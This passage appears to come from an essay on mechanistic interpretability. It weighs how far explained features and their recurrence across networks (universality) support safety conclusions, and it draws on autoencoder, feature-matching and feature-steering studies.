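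Lindsey and colleagues make a similar point about their own method. If they used it on a model and found nothing wrong, they would treat this as only modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed the relevant computation. A weighted success rate is useful for judging safety only if researchers measure the effects in the situations they are worried about.

### What recurrence across networks supports

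Universality, the claim that different networks learn similar features, seems to let a few explained cases support a much wider conclusion. High-low frequency detectors appear in several image classifiers and work by the same mechanism, so their explanation applies beyond InceptionV1. In the most hopeful version Olah describes, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and find the same entries across models.

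Autoencoder features also recur across models to some extent. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their small model from different random starting values and matched each feature in one copy with the most similar feature in the other. The median correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They describe this as the weakest form of universality, because the two models had the same design and training data.

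If a feature recurs in a hundred networks, its explanation may hold in all of them, but its recurrence is not evidence about their other features. In the invented example, a hundred networks could share the same 30 surprising successes and the same 270 failures.

Recurring features may also be a poor guide to the rest. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the features that kept reappearing were easier to interpret than those that did not. The experiment compared autoencoders trained on a single network, so the pattern may not hold for features that recur across different networks. If it does, the recurrence of high-low frequency detectors makes their explanation more trustworthy but also makes them less typical of unexplained features.

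The features that failed to recur were not just noise, because together they occupied much the same region of the model's activations in each autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders often divided up the same underlying structure in different ways. A feature that doesn't recur may therefore be one of several possible ways to describe that structure.

Critics of interpretability research sometimes rely on universality as much as its supporters do. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, wanted to test Anthropic's claims about the features of Claude 3 Sonnet. They had no access to that model, so they used Llama 3.1 and assumed that similar models learn similar features. They could find features and use them to change the model's output, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the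 context. They concluded that the approach works well in selected cases but is often not reliable enough for safety. If features differ widely between models, their results with Llama and Anthropic's successes with Claude may each be weak evidence about the other model.

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers who extend a finding to a new setting should state the conditions under which it would carry over. For universality, an obvious condition is that the new network has the feature. The rates above come from models that are small or now old, such as GPT-2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Explanations of features that older and newer networks share may well still hold. But abilities that only newer models have may depend on features that no earlier network contained,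 so there would be no earlier explanations of those features to carry over.
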